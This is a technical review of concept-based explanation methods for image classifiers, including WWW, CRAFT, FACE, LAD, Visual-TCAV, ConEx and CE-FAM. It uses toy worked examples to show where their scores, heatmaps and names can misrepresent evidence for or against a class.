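Ahn and colleagues describe this as a Taylor approximation of the Shapley value. They cite Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, who use the terms differently. Khakzar and colleagues call the formula a neuron's marginal contribution, meaning the effect of removing it while all the others stay. To approximate the Shapley value, they apply Integrated Gradients to the neurons, raising the activations from zero in 50 steps. The label "Shapley value" had already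 moved to the simpler formula in *LINe* (2023), by two of WWW's three authors. (It is unrelated to *LINE*, the 2026 method that removed a volcano from a scene.)

In the last hidden layer, WWW's formula gives a contribution of the same size as the Shapley value, so the label is not very misleading there. In earlier layers, the two can differ. For example, for min(1, a + b) with both activations at 1, the formula gives each neuron 0. Integrated Gradients gives each neuron one half, because the output rises over the first half of the path and then stays level. The Shapley value for each neuron is also one half.

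The version based on Integrated Gradients also keeps the sign, and its scores add up to the difference between the actual output and the output with the whole layer at zero. WWW's scores have neither property. Khakzar and colleagues, like *LINe*, used absolute values to decide which neurons to keep. The size of the effect may be enough for that purpose, since a neuron that strongly opposes a class is important too. But WWW also uses its scores to weight a heatmap, where a viewer will take brightness as support for the class.

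### The robin and the branch

To show where one concept is, WWW uses the activation map of the corresponding neuron. To show where the important neurons responded overall, it adds up their activation maps, each multiplied by its score:

M(x) = Σ_u w_u(x) · A_u(x)

The sum includes only the highest-scoring neurons in the layer. The toy bird classifier has only three neurons in this layer, so we can include them all. Their pooled activations are 1, 0.5 and 2, and their weights for "robin" are 3, 2 and −1.

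| Neuron | Signed contribution | WWW's score | Score times activation map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red breast | 3 | 3 | [12, 0; 0, 0] |
| Beak | 1 | 1 | [0, 2; 0, 0] |
| Branch | −2 | 2 | [0, 0; 8, 8] |
| Total | 2 | 6 | [12, 2; 8, 8] |

In this heatmap, each branch cell is four times as bright as the beak, and the branch accounts for 16 of the 30 units. The Class Activation Map for the same photograph is [12, 4; −4, −4]. A viewer of WWW's heatmap would think that the branch helped the network recognise a robin, but the branch lowered the logit by two points. An explanation that listed only the top two neurons would include the branch and leave out the beak.

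If the branch's weight were +1 instead of −1, the logit would be 6 instead of 2, but WWW's scores and heatmap would be the same. A user therefore cannot tell from them whether the branch counted for or against "robin".

The mean of the Class Activation Map equals the logit, but the mean of WWW's heatmap does not. Averaging the activation map A_k gives the pooled activation a_k. In the last hidden layer, the gradient of the logit is the weight W_k for a pooled activation, so WWW's score is |W_k| · a_k. The two means are therefore:

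Class Activation Map: Σ_k W_k · a_k

WWW's heatmap: Σ_k |W_k| · a_k · a_k

For the toy photograph, the Class Activation Map has a mean of 2, and WWW's heatmap has a mean of 3 × 1² + 2 × 0.5² + 1 × 2² = 7.5.

Apart from the missing sign, the formulas differ because WWW counts each activation twice, once in the score and once in the map, which makes neurons with large activations stand out more. Restoring the sign alone would not correct the total. The heatmap would be [12, 2; −8, −8], and its mean of −0.5 would suggest that the photograph contained slightly more evidence against "robin" than for it. In a real network, the total also changes because the heatmap includes only the top neurons.

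These figures follow the formulas in the paper. Ahn and colleagues' published code calculates the scores in one script and draws the heatmaps in another. Anyone who wants to use the code to separate evidence for a class from evidence against it should check whether the code takes the absolute value, as the paper does.

The missing sign probably matters least when the network is confident, because a high logit requires large positive contributions. A neuron that counts against the class is more likely to be near the top of the list when the logit is lower and the evidence is mixed, which is also when a user most needs an explanation.

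Ahn and colleagues illustrate the regions and contributions with examples but do not score either against a known answer. Kuroki and Yamasaki later found that, on average, WWW's regions matched human-marked areas less closely than CLIP-Dissect's did.

### Comparing a photograph with its class

The other half of WWW's explanation compares the photograph with what is normal for its class. For each neuron k and class l, WWW averages the contributions over the class's n sample images, a calculation it takes from *LINe*:

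C_kl = (1/n) Σ_x w_k(x)

The neurons with the highest averages make up the class explanation. To draw a class heatmap, WWW weights the neurons' activation maps by these averages instead of by their contributions in the photograph. It then calculates the cosine similarity of the two heatmaps. Neither heatmap has negative values, so their similarity is between 0 and 1.

Suppose the average contributions for robins are 4 for the red breast neuron, 2 for the beak neuron and 0.5 for the branch neuron. The class heatmap for the toy photograph is then [16, 4; 2, 2]. Its similarity to the photograph's own heatmap, [12, 2; 8, 8], is 0.83. If the branch neuron had been half as active, the similarity would have been 0.99. The unusually strong response to the branch makes the photograph less typical of the robins the network has seen.

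In the tench example, the similarity was high even though the two lists of neurons differed, so different neurons had highlighted much the same region. In a misclassified example, the similarity to the predicted class was only 0.19, but it was 0.47 when the researchers built the class explanation for the correct class instead. Two other misclassified examples in the supplement follow the same pattern. A user who sees only the predicted class would have the 0.19 as a warning but could not tell from it what the right answer was.

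The researchers tested this warning on the whole ImageNet validation set with a ResNet-50. They checked how well low heatmap similarity identified wrong predictions and compared it with the network's own confidence, the highest softmax probability. They report an area under the ROC curve of 0.903 for heatmap similarity and 0.808 for confidence. This area is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction scores lower than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing would give 0.5.

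This is the paper's strongest result apart from naming. It is also plausible, given that *LINe* used the same class averages to detect images of a kind that a network had not been trained on. *LINe* keeps only the neurons that usually matter for the predicted class and limits how much each one can contribute. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it misclassified 36 per cent of unfamiliar images as familiar when set to accept 95 per cent of the familiar ones, against about 50 per cent for the best earlier method in the comparison.

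The misprediction test does not support WWW's names, because the heatmaps would be the same if every neuron had the wrong name. It also does not show that a bright region helped the predicted class. In the toy example, the branch lowers the similarity because its response is unusually strong for a robin, and it would do so whether its weight was −1 or +1. Softmax confidence is also a simple baseline. Comparing the contribution scores alone, without activation maps, would have shown whether the regions added anything to the warning.

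## Finding concepts by factorising activations

WWW attaches words to single neurons, although a concept may involve several. Matrix factorisation searches for combinations of neurons, usually in a layer's activations on many pictures of one class. Most such methods leave the combinations unnamed, but a 2026 method starts with the concepts' names.

### Splitting one table into two

Non-negative matrix factorisation begins with a table A that has one row per picture (or piece of a picture) and one column per neuron. It approximates A as the product of two smaller tables that contain no negative numbers:

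A ≈ U Wᵀ

Each column of W is a concept direction, and each row of U gives the amount of each concept in one picture. An algorithm adjusts U and W to minimise the squared differences between A and UWᵀ. The user chooses the number of concepts, often 25.

Suppose we show the toy bird classifier two more photographs and ask for two concepts. The middle columns below are A, and the last two are U.

| Photograph | Red breast | Beak | Branch | Amount of concept 1 | Amount of concept 2 |
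|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the original) | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Concept 1 has the direction (2, 1, 0) and concept 2 has the direction (0, 0, 1). The original photograph is 0.5 × (2, 1, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) = (1, 0.5, 2). The activations for the red breast and the beak always rise together in these photographs, so the factorisation merges them into one concept, which we might call "front of a bird".

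The weights for "robin" are 3, 2 and −1. One unit of "front of a bird" therefore adds 2 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 8 to the logit, and one unit of "branch" subtracts 1. In the original photograph, the two concepts contribute 4 and −2, giving a logit of 2.

Another pair of concepts also fits the same table with zero reconstruction error. It keeps (2, 1, 0) but replaces "branch" with (1, 0.5, 2), a "bird on a branch". The original photograph is now exactly one unit of "bird on a branch", which contributes +2, and the explanation no longer shows the evidence against "robin". Reconstruction error therefore provides no basis for choosing between the two pairs.

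Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, divided the logit in this way. Their method, ICE, gives every position in the last activation maps its own row, so a ResNet-50 yields 49 rows per photograph. Laying a concept's 49 amounts back out in a grid produces a presence map. The logit is then

y = Σ_j s_j · (p_j · w) + r · w + b

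Here s_j is the average amount of concept j in the photograph, p_j is the concept's direction, w holds the class weights and b is the bias. The term r is the average of what the factorisation did not reproduce. A list of concepts omits r, even though r · w may be large.

Zhang and colleagues also tried clustering and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most and allows negative amounts. PCA reproduced the network's predictions best, but people found its concepts hard to recognise. Participants saw a picture with one concept highlighted and chose which of five sets of examples matched it. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, they were right 74 per cent of the time with non-negative factorisation, 66 per cent with clustering and 38 per cent with PCA. The difference between non-negative factorisation and clustering was statistically significant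 on an Inception-V3 but not on the ResNet-50.

### CRAFT: crops, sub-concepts and heatmaps

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, factorise crops of photographs instead of positions. They take all the photographs the network assigned to a class, including those it got wrong, because they want to explain the network, not the labels. They cut these into crops, resize each crop, run it through the network and average each of its activation maps, which gives one row of A per crop. To show what a concept means, CRAFT displays the crops that contain the most of it. For a new photograph, it keeps W fixed and searches for the non-negative amounts of each concept that best reproduce the activations.

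In the paper's best example, a ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". An ordinary heatmap did not explain the error. CRAFT found two influential concepts, which the researchers interpreted as dirt and ski pants, and located the ski pants on the astronaut's legs. People often wear ski pants to clear snow from a driveway, so the network had probably learned to associate them with shovels. Few people would have thought to test for ski pants in advance. To confirm the explanation, someone would still have to edit the ski pants in the photograph and check whether the classification changed.

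The last layers of a classifier tend to merge everything that belongs to one class, so a concept found there may mix several things. CRAFT tries to separate them recursively, by selecting the 10 per cent of crops where the unclear concept is strongest and factorising their activations from an earlier layer. In tests with people, the sub-concepts seemed more coherent than the original concepts.

Fel and colleagues compared CRAFT's ranking of concepts by Sobol index with a ranking based on TCAV, using 100,000 ImageNet photographs and five repetitions. Removing concepts in the Sobol order lowered the logit faster. However, the importance score describes the class as a whole, while the location comes from the individual photograph.

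To locate a concept, CRAFT computes how its amount would change with each pixel. The amount comes from a search, so there is no ready formula to differentiate, but the search's result satisfies certain conditions. For example, no small change to a positive amount can reduce the error. Differentiating these conditions, a technique called implicit differentiation, gives the slope. In the toy example, the amount of "front of a bird" changes as (2 × red breast + beak) / 5, so raising the red breast activation by 1 raises the amount by 0.4. Backpropagation then carries the gradient down through the network as usual. Grad-CAM or any other heatmap method can use the concept's amount in place of the logit, which produces a presence map rather than a relevance map.

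Fel and colleagues criticise ICE for treating grass at the top of a picture and grass at the bottom as different concepts. This seems inconsistent with ICE's formula, which applies the same directions at every position. They are more convincing about the weaknesses of their own method, CRAFT. They acknowledge that the factorisation may have more than one solution, but report that their results varied little between runs. This is only partly reassuring, since an algorithm may keep finding the same solution even when others are equally good. They also ran CRAFT on a network with random weights and found mostly colour-based concepts, so the concepts CRAFT finds do depend on what a network has learned.

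### A common framework and its guarantee

In their 2023 framework paper, Fel and colleagues showed that these methods all learn a dictionary by minimising the same squared error, but under different constraints. The table gives results for the last layer of a ResNet-50, averaged over ten ImageNet classes. Instability measures how much the concepts change when a method learns them from different subsets of the pictures.

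| Method | Constraint | Relative error | Share of amounts equal to zero | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | Each row uses exactly one concept | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| PCA | All directions are at right angles | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Non-negative factorisation | No negative numbers | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

Non-negative factorisation is a reasonable compromise because it reproduces the activations almost as well as PCA, and its concepts are much more stable. But even PCA's error is more than half the size of the activations, so all three dictionaries omit a lot.

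The second half of the framework scores how important each concept is. Once a dictionary exists, the concept amounts can be treated as inputs to the rest of the network, so any method that scores pixels can score concepts instead. This gives importance scores for single photographs, which CRAFT lacked. For the class "lemon", peel texture was the most important concept in 90 per cent of the pictures. The same texture explained why the network had classified an orange as a lemon. When the most important concept was a pile of round yellow objects, the network was right only 40 per cent of the time.

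The framework's guarantee for the last layer covers single ablation, gradient times activation, Integrated Gradients and RISE. All four rank concepts perfectly, both for deletion and for tests that restore concepts one at a time, and they predict the effect of removing any group of concepts, up to a constant scale. The proof assumes that the output is a logit that is linear in the concept amounts, and that removing a concept means setting its amount to zero. The guarantee applies to the reconstructed activations, not the original ones, so it does not account for the residual.

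Sobol indices are not on the list because they have no sign. The toy neurons for red breast, beak and branch contribute 3, 1 and −2 to the logit, so the Sobol order is red breast, branch, beak. Removing them in that order takes the logit from 2 to −1, then 1, then 0. Removing them in order of signed contribution (red breast, beak, branch) takes it to −1, then −2, then 0, so the logit is lower after the second removal.

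The guarantee covers only the ranking, not the concepts. Both solutions to the toy table satisfy all the guarantee's conditions, even the solution in which the evidence against "robin" disappears, and a dictionary of meaningless directions would satisfy them too.

### Keeping the prediction as well as the activations

A small reconstruction error can also change the network's answer. In the toy classifier, an error of 0.5 in the red breast neuron shifts the logit by 1.5, while the same error in the branch neuron shifts it by 0.5. Factorisation treats the two errors alike because it doesn't use the class weights. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) started with photographs that a ResNet-34 had classified correctly and replaced their activations with CRAFT's reconstructions. The network then classified only 40 per cent of the "train" photographs correctly.

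Their method, FACE, adds a penalty to the objective:

½ ‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ · KL(h(A) ‖ h(UWᵀ))

The KL divergence measures how much the class probabilities from the reconstruction, h(UWᵀ), differ from the original ones, h(A), and λ sets the weight given to this divergence. On ten ImageNet classes, the average divergence for a MobileNetV2 was 0.40 with CRAFT and 0.22 with FACE. For a ResNet-34, it fell only from 0.24 with CRAFT to 0.22 with FACE.

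FACE sometimes found less intuitive concepts than CRAFT. In a classifier of celebrity photographs, CRAFT's top concept for the class "grey hair" showed hair, while FACE's showed facial features. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the classifier relies on the face. The penalty alone does not justify that conclusion, because it checks that 25 concepts together lead to the right probabilities, and many different sets of 25 could do so. Changing the hair or the face in the photographs would be a better test.

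### Starting with the words

With ICE, CRAFT and FACE, the user has to name the concepts. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) introduces Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), which builds the names into the factorisation. A language model proposes 25 short phrases for a class, such as "pointy ears" and "green eyes" for a cat. To find where each phrase applies, the method makes copies of the photograph, each with a small red circle at a different point on a grid, and CLIP compares every copy with every phrase. This produces a similarity map for each phrase.

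The maps take the place of U, and the method does not change them. It learns only W, the directions that best reproduce the classifier's activations given those maps:

minimise ½ ‖A − SWᵀ‖², with no negative numbers in W

Here S holds the similarity maps, and each row of A corresponds to one position in one photograph. The classifier's weights stay fixed. Each direction is paired with a phrase from the start, so "maple neck" refers to the same direction in every picture of an electric guitar.

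To explain a new photograph, LAD keeps W fixed and solves for the amounts again, without CLIP. Akash and colleagues present this as an advantage because the classifier's activations then determine the result. The new map for "pointy ears" therefore shows where the activations resemble a learned direction. If that direction includes something besides ears, the map will highlight that too.

### What the scores measure

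Akash and colleagues used concept insertion and deletion to compare LAD with the three earlier methods. Insertion starts with no concepts, adds them in order of importance and measures how quickly the network returns to its prediction. Deletion removes the most important concepts first and measures how quickly the network loses the prediction. Higher scores are better for both measures here, although the 2023 framework paper uses the opposite convention for deletion.

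| Method | ImageNet insertion | ImageNet deletion | Places365 insertion | Places365 deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAD | 0.973 | 0.902 | 0.972 | 0.880 |
| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 | 0.925 | 0.919 |
| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 | 0.868 | 0.828 |
| ICE | 0.907 | 0.545 | 0.887 | 0.631 |

The tests used a ResNet-34 on 500 ImageNet classes and a ResNet-50 on 364 Places365 scene types. LAD was best on insertion and FACE on deletion, so LAD adds names with little loss in performance in these tests.

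The scores are areas under or over a curve, which are easier to interpret when converted to numbers of concepts. If the first of 25 concepts always restores the prediction, and straight lines join the points on the curve, the area is 1 − 0.5/25 = 0.98. LAD's score of 0.973 on ImageNet therefore means that one concept is usually enough to restore the prediction, while ICE needs about three. In the deletion test, the prediction disappears after removing about two concepts for FACE, three for LAD, five for CRAFT and twelve for ICE.

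The insertion scores are so close to this ceiling that they are weak evidence of faithfulness. LAD's score rose from 0.941 with 10 concepts per class to 0.992 with 100, which Akash and colleagues describe as an improvement in faithfulness, but the ceiling rose too, from 0.95 to 0.995. The scores also don't show that "green eyes" alone is enough for the network to recognise a cat. LAD learns all its directions from pictures of a single class, so each direction may contain much of the activity typical of the whole animal.

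To test whether the words matter, Akash and colleagues let the algorithm learn both tables from the same activations, as ordinary factorisation does. The insertion score fell only from 0.973 to 0.942, but the deletion score fell from 0.902 to 0.507. They conclude that language steers the method towards directions that matter to the classifier. However, the experiment both removed the words and let the maps vary freely. A better control would have used fixed maps for unrelated phrases. If those also scored about 0.9, the gain would come from fixing the maps and not from what the words mean.

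A low deletion score does not necessarily mean that the concepts are wrong. If a classifier can recognise a cat from either its ears or its eyes, and a dictionary correctly separates the two, the prediction will fail only after both concepts are deleted. A dictionary that blends them will get a higher score because the prediction will fail after fewer deletions.

On a vision transformer, LAD scored 0.98 for insertion and 0.02 for deletion. The class token kept its information from the original image, so removing concepts from the patch tokens had almost no effect. The maps were also poor. For a crocodile, the "cold blooded" map highlighted the surrounding rock and water.

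### A contribution to what?

For each photograph, LAD lists the named concepts with their maps and a percentage for each one. This looks like a complete joint explanation. The percentage comes from the formula

c_k = ‖s_k‖ · ‖w_k‖ / Σ_j ‖s_j‖ · ‖w_j‖

where s_k contains the amounts of concept k at all positions in the photograph, w_k is its direction, and ‖·‖ is the length of a list of numbers (the square root of the sum of squares). Akash and colleagues accurately call this the concept's share of the reconstruction. It contains no logit and no class weights.

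Suppose LAD found one concept for each neuron in the toy classifier. The lengths for the original photograph would be 4 for the red breast, 2 for the beak and 5.7 for the branch, whose neuron responds in two cells. These are 34, 17 and 49 per cent of the total. The branch would come first, although it lowers the logit for "robin" by two points. Changing its weight from −1 to 0 or +1 would leave all three percentages the same. Like the presence maps, the percentages describe what the layer detected and do not explain why the classifier produced its output.

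The insertion and deletion tests involve the network's output, but they are not evidence for these percentages. Akash and colleagues do not say how they ranked the concepts in the tests. If they used Sobol indices, as FACE does, the results would support that ranking but not the percentages.

LAD could report each concept's actual contribution to the class logit using Zhang and colleagues' formula, which applies because the last layer of the convolutional networks LAD explains only averages and adds. The contribution would be the concept's average amount multiplied by its direction's effect on the logit, with a positive value supporting the class and a negative value opposing it. The residual would account for the rest of the logit.

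### Cues that nobody listed

CRAFT found the ski pants because it took its concepts from the network's activations. In LAD, a concept can only appear if the language model listed it. The prompt covers surroundings as well as parts, so the lists include some shortcuts, such as "stage lighting" for electric guitars and "paramedics nearby" for ambulances, but people already associate these things with the class. A language model prompted about shovels might list snow but would be unlikely to list ski pants. It might also omit the coloured plasters that Achtibat and colleagues found to influence a skin-lesion classifier. LAD also uses CLIP to rank the proposed phrases by how well they match the class's average picture, which favours typical features over unusual ones.

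When a cue is missing from the vocabulary, the algorithm still fits the activations it causes, so it can attribute them to a listed phrase. As an extreme example, suppose a toy vocabulary contains only "red breast". CLIP similarities rarely fall to zero, so let the map be 0.4 in the top-left cell, where the breast is, and 0.2 in the other three. The best direction for the original photograph is then about (5.7, 1.4, 5.7), with as much weight on the branch neuron as on the red breast neuron. When LAD solves for the amounts again, the map for "red breast" is as bright on the branch as on the breast. The mixing should be less severe with 25 phrases and many photographs, but the user would still see a familiar phrase matched to the wrong part of an image.

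LAD's accuracy score does not detect this problem. The network made the same prediction from the reconstruction as from the original activations on essentially every ImageNet picture, but it could do so even if several names were wrong. A large gap between a concept's CLIP map and its final map would be a better warning sign. Users could also run CRAFT alongside LAD and look for concepts that match none of the phrases.

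The results on medical images suggest that the choice of phrases matters. On photographs of the retina, LAD had the highest deletion score, 0.954 against 0.863 for FACE. It also scored highest on skin lesions, but its score was only 0.418. Most of the named concepts in the skin images fell on the edge of the lesion or the skin around it. For example, "fluid filled" and "thin membrane" formed a ring around a vascular lesion. Akash and colleagues explain that removing these concepts left the texture inside the lesion largely untouched, and that dermatologists consider this texture the most important evidence.

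## Starting from words and locating them in the network

LAD learns the directions for all of a class's phrases at once because the directions must together reproduce the layer's activations. Visual-TCAV, ConEx and CE-FAM don't have this requirement. Each searches a trained classifier's activations for one named concept at a time, such as "yellow beak". If the search succeeds, a researcher can read the concept from the activations, but the classifier may not have used it.

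A decision may not depend on a concept even when the concept appears in the regions that mattered to the decision. *CAVLI* (2023) measures the overlap between those regions and the regions of a photograph associated with the concept, and treats a high overlap as a sign that the decision depends on the concept. The reasoning is that if the decision "zebra" depends on stripes, the overlap should be high. But stripes cover the whole animal, so the overlap would be just as high for a network that relied on body shape.

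### Visual-TCAV: directions from example pictures

TCAV gives a class-level score for a concept, with no location and no contribution for a single photograph. De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, added both. The user collects pictures of the concept, about 30 or more, and 500 random ones. The method subtracts the average activations for the random pictures from the average for the concept pictures, then averages over positions. This gives one weight p_k per neuron. The presence map is a weighted sum of the activation maps:

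M = ReLU(Σ_k p_k · A_k)

The method rescales this map so that 0 is a typical response to random pictures and 1 is a typical strong response to the user's examples.

To measure contribution, the method applies Integrated Gradients to the layer's activations instead of the pixels. This gives every cell of every activation map a share of the class's logit. The method keeps only the positive shares, weights each neuron's share by p_k (if positive), multiplies the result by the presence map and adds up the cells. A concept therefore scores highly only if its neurons raise the logit at the positions where it appears. When a ResNet-50 classified an ox as a dalmatian, the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the "dalmatian" score.

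Because the method discards negative shares, it can't identify evidence against a class. In the toy bird classifier, the branch lowers the logit for "robin" by two points, but its score would be 0, the same as for a concept with no effect. De Santis and colleagues also warn that the scores don't add up to the prediction, because related concepts such as "car" and "wheel" can share the same evidence.

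### ConEx: examples without a human collector

ConEx, by Elisha and colleagues, keeps much of this design but automates the collection of examples. The language model GPT-4o lists attributes for each class, such as "floppy ears" and "friendly expression" for golden retrievers. GroundedSAM, a model that outlines whatever a phrase describes, then searches for each attribute in pictures of that class. ConEx drops an attribute if GroundedSAM finds it in fewer than 15 per cent of the pictures, and also checks how much of the object the outlined regions cover. About 3,600 concepts remained for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

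For each concept, ConEx takes 100 outlined regions that show it and 100 that show other concepts. It masks the rest of the picture at every layer, so that the background doesn't affect the direction. The difference between the two averages, pooled over positions, gives a weight v_k for each neuron. ConEx then explains a new photograph in four steps:

1. *Presence map.* M = min(1, ReLU(Σ_k v_k · A_k) / n), where n is the strongest response to the average example of the concept.
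2. *Product with relevance.* C = M · Σ_k ReLU(v_k) · R_k, where R_k is neuron k's relevance map for the class, from layer-wise relevance propagation.
3. *Weight.* ConEx blacks out the region where M is above average and runs the classifier again. If the probability of the class changes from p to p′, the weight is w = (p − p′) / p.
4. *Final map.* ConEx multiplies each concept's C by its w and adds up the results for all the concepts on the class's list.

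The second and third steps are meant to show that the network uses a concept, not only that the concept is present. But blacking out a region can't separate two concepts in the same place, so "yellow beak" and "curved beak" would get nearly the same weight.

Multiplying relevance by this weight can also give a concept the wrong sign. Suppose the toy classifier has one other class, "sparrow", whose logit is always 2, so the probability of "robin" is 0.5. Let each concept correspond to one neuron, with a presence of 1 wherever that neuron is active. The branch's relevance for "robin" is −1 in each bottom cell. Blacking out the branch raises the probability of "robin" to 0.88, so its weight is (0.5 − 0.88) / 0.5 = −0.76. Multiplying the two negatives gives +0.76 in each cell, so the final map shows the branch as support for "robin". In the full map, [2.7, 0.5; 0.8, 0.8], both branch cells are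 brighter than the beak.

This follows from the published formulas. It probably happens less often in practice, because the final map includes only concepts from the class's own list, and most of those should support the class. But for the same reason, the map will usually omit evidence against the class.

### CE-FAM: reading the classifier through CLIP

CE-FAM, which Kuroki and Yamasaki presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025, needs no example pictures for its concepts. It attaches a small side network to the classifier. For a ResNet-50, the side network takes the pooled activations from four layers, 3,840 numbers in all, and turns them into 512. Training on ImageNet photographs brings these 512 numbers close to CLIP's vector for the same photograph. Users can then score any phrase t by comparing the side network's output h(z) with CLIP's vector for the phrase, E(t):

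S_t = h(z) · E(t)

To find the concept's region, CE-FAM applies Grad-CAM to S_t instead of the logit. Each of the four layers gives its own map, and the method chooses the layer whose neurons matter most to S_t.

To measure the concept's contribution, the method ranks that layer's neurons by their importance to the concept score S_t and masks the top ones, for example the top 20, one after another. It records how far the classifier's probability for the class falls as it masks more neurons. The contribution is the area under the curve of this drop against the number of masked neurons, and it can be negative if the probability rises.

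Combining neurons also makes the explanation less repetitive. For a photograph of a tench, WWW lists several neurons named "fish" with similar regions, while CE-FAM gives one region and one contribution.

The masking has two weaknesses. First, it replaces a neuron's pooled activation with the average over all neurons in the layer, which can raise the neuron's activation. In the toy classifier, the average is 1.17 and the beak neuron's value is 0.5. Masking the beak neuron would raise the logit for "robin" from 2 to 3.3, so the beak would seem to count against "robin". This is less likely in a real layer, where most of the thousands of neurons have low activations and the important ones usually have above-average activations.

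The second weakness, which is harder to avoid, is that the side network can use any cue that helps it predict CLIP's vector. If nearly every robin in the training photographs stood on a lawn, the network could learn to predict "lawn" from the red breast neuron. Masking that neuron would lower the probability of "robin", and the explanation would attribute the drop to the lawn. A user might notice the error, because the region for "lawn" would be on the bird's breast.

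### The indigo bunting

Kuroki and Yamasaki used CE-FAM to investigate why a ResNet-50 had classified a photograph of an indigo bunting, a songbird whose males are mostly blue, as a goldfinch. They took their concepts from a list of 85 animal attributes and calculated each one's contribution to "indigo bunting". "Yellow", a typical goldfinch colour, had a large negative contribution. When they masked the regions that CE-FAM had marked as yellow, patch by patch, the order of the two classes reversed and the network classified the bird correctly.

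Something in those regions had therefore tipped the decision towards "goldfinch". It is less certain that the colour was responsible, since the masks also covered shapes and textures. In Kuroki and Yamasaki's own tests, CE-FAM was also worse at locating colours than methods that use single neurons. Recolouring the yellow areas would test the colour directly, and masking areas of the same size elsewhere would show whether any loss of detail had the same effect. The example is a single photograph, and Kuroki and Yamasaki acknowledge that they have no known correct contributions to compare with the ones they calculated.

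### Concepts that a network detects but does not use

A small example shows how a classifier's activations can contain a concept that the classifier ignores. Suppose neuron a responds to beaks and to bright light, and neuron b responds only to bright light:

a = beak + light

b = light

Subtracting b from a gives the exact amount of beak. But if the logit for a class equals b, beaks have no effect on it.

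*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) therefore uses two directions per concept. The decoding direction, here (1, −1), reads the concept from the activations. The encoding direction describes how the activations change when there is more of the concept. Here it is (1, 0), since a beak activates only neuron a. A step along the decoding direction lowers the logit by 1, which would suggest that beaks count against the class, while a step along the encoding direction correctly leaves the logit unchanged.

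Visual-TCAV and ConEx use one direction for both purposes. If light is equally common in pictures with and without beaks, the difference between their averages is (1, 0), the encoding direction. Both methods also use this direction for reading, so a bright picture with no beak can produce a presence map for "beak". Visual-TCAV partly corrects for this by subtracting the typical response to random pictures. CE-FAM's gradients are closer to the decoding direction, so its region would be more accurate here, but masking neuron a to measure the contribution removes the light along with the beak.

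De Santis and colleagues tested how far detection and use differ in practice. They trained five small networks to recognise cucumbers, taxis and zebras, after adding the class's letter (C, T or Z) in a coloured square to none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of each network's training pictures. They then tested the networks on pictures with the wrong letters. Accuracy fell as the share of lettered training pictures rose, which showed that the networks relied more on the letters and less on the objects. TCAV didn't reflect this change, and gave high scores to both objects and letters for all four networks trained with letters. Visual-TCAV's contributions mostly followed the accuracy.

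The presence maps in this experiment give some support to the idea that networks keep mainly the information they use. The network trained without letters did not detect them, and the one trained with letters on every picture hardly detected the objects. However, these networks were small and had only three classes, and the maps came from the last convolutional layer.

The experiment also revealed a network using the absence of concepts as evidence, which no map of where concepts are present can show. The network trained with letters on every picture ignored the Z and classified any picture without a C or a T as a zebra. Visual-TCAV correctly gave the Z a contribution of almost zero, but it could not attribute the classification to the absence of the other two letters.

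Larger networks provide clearer evidence that the directions that best detect concepts are not always the ones the network uses most. Doumanoglou and colleagues compared their directions with those from principal component analysis (PCA) in a ResNet-18 that classifies scenes. Their concept detectors matched their labels with an average precision of 0.82, against 0.26 for PCA. But their directions had less influence on the output, averaging 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.73 for PCA. The PCA directions may have more influence partly because each one mixes several features.

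### Concept contribution maps

Doumanoglou and colleagues use both directions to calculate concept contribution maps. Concept i's contribution to a class at position p is

C_i(p) = (w · s_i) × (v_i(p) − v_i⁰(p))

Here w is the vector of class weights and s_i is the concept's encoding direction, so their dot product is the effect of one unit of the concept on the logit. The amount of the concept at position p, v_i(p), comes from the decoding direction. The baseline v_i⁰(p) is the amount in an artificial set of activations that puts every concept detector at its decision threshold. In the example with the beak and the light, w is (0, 1) and s is (1, 0), so their dot product is 0 and the contribution map is blank even where the presence map is bright. Unlike Visual-TCAV's scores, the contributions can be negative.

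The formula applies to networks that end in average pooling and a linear layer. The contributions account for the difference between the class's logit and the baseline's logit, apart from a correction term and a residual. The method groups similar patches by their activations, and researchers name the groups afterwards rather than starting from words. To favour concepts the network uses, the method also rewards sets of directions for which the network's prediction is uncertain whenever every detector's output is inconclusive.

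In *Why Fake?*, Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026) applied the method to a network that distinguishes real faces from manipulated ones. They extracted 16 concepts and measured how consistently a push along each concept's encoding direction changed the output. The table shows four of these concepts. Its fake faces come from DeepFakes, one of four manipulation methods in the data. The last column runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no consistent effect.

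| Concept | Share of real test faces with it | Share of DeepFakes test faces with it | Influence on "real" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real nose and mouth | 89.5% | 2.8% | 0.99 |
| Real mouth | 89.4% | 6.7% | 0.09 |
| Background | 100% | 100% | −0.13 |
| Unnamed | 0% | 0% | 0.98 |

The first two concepts are almost equally good at separating real faces from these fakes, but only the first consistently influences the detector. A researcher who relied on presence would have considered both important evidence. Pushing in the direction of the unnamed concept reliably makes the detector output "real", but the network never detected that concept in any face, so the concept cannot explain any decision. Names can also mislead. The researchers called another concept "fake forehead", although the network detected it in nearly every real face and it had a negligible effect on the output.

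To test all the concepts together, Vanian and colleagues took the activations for one face and replaced its concept amounts with those of a second face. The detector's answer then matched its answer for the second face 87 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the 16 concepts together account for most of the decision, but it does not confirm any single contribution map.

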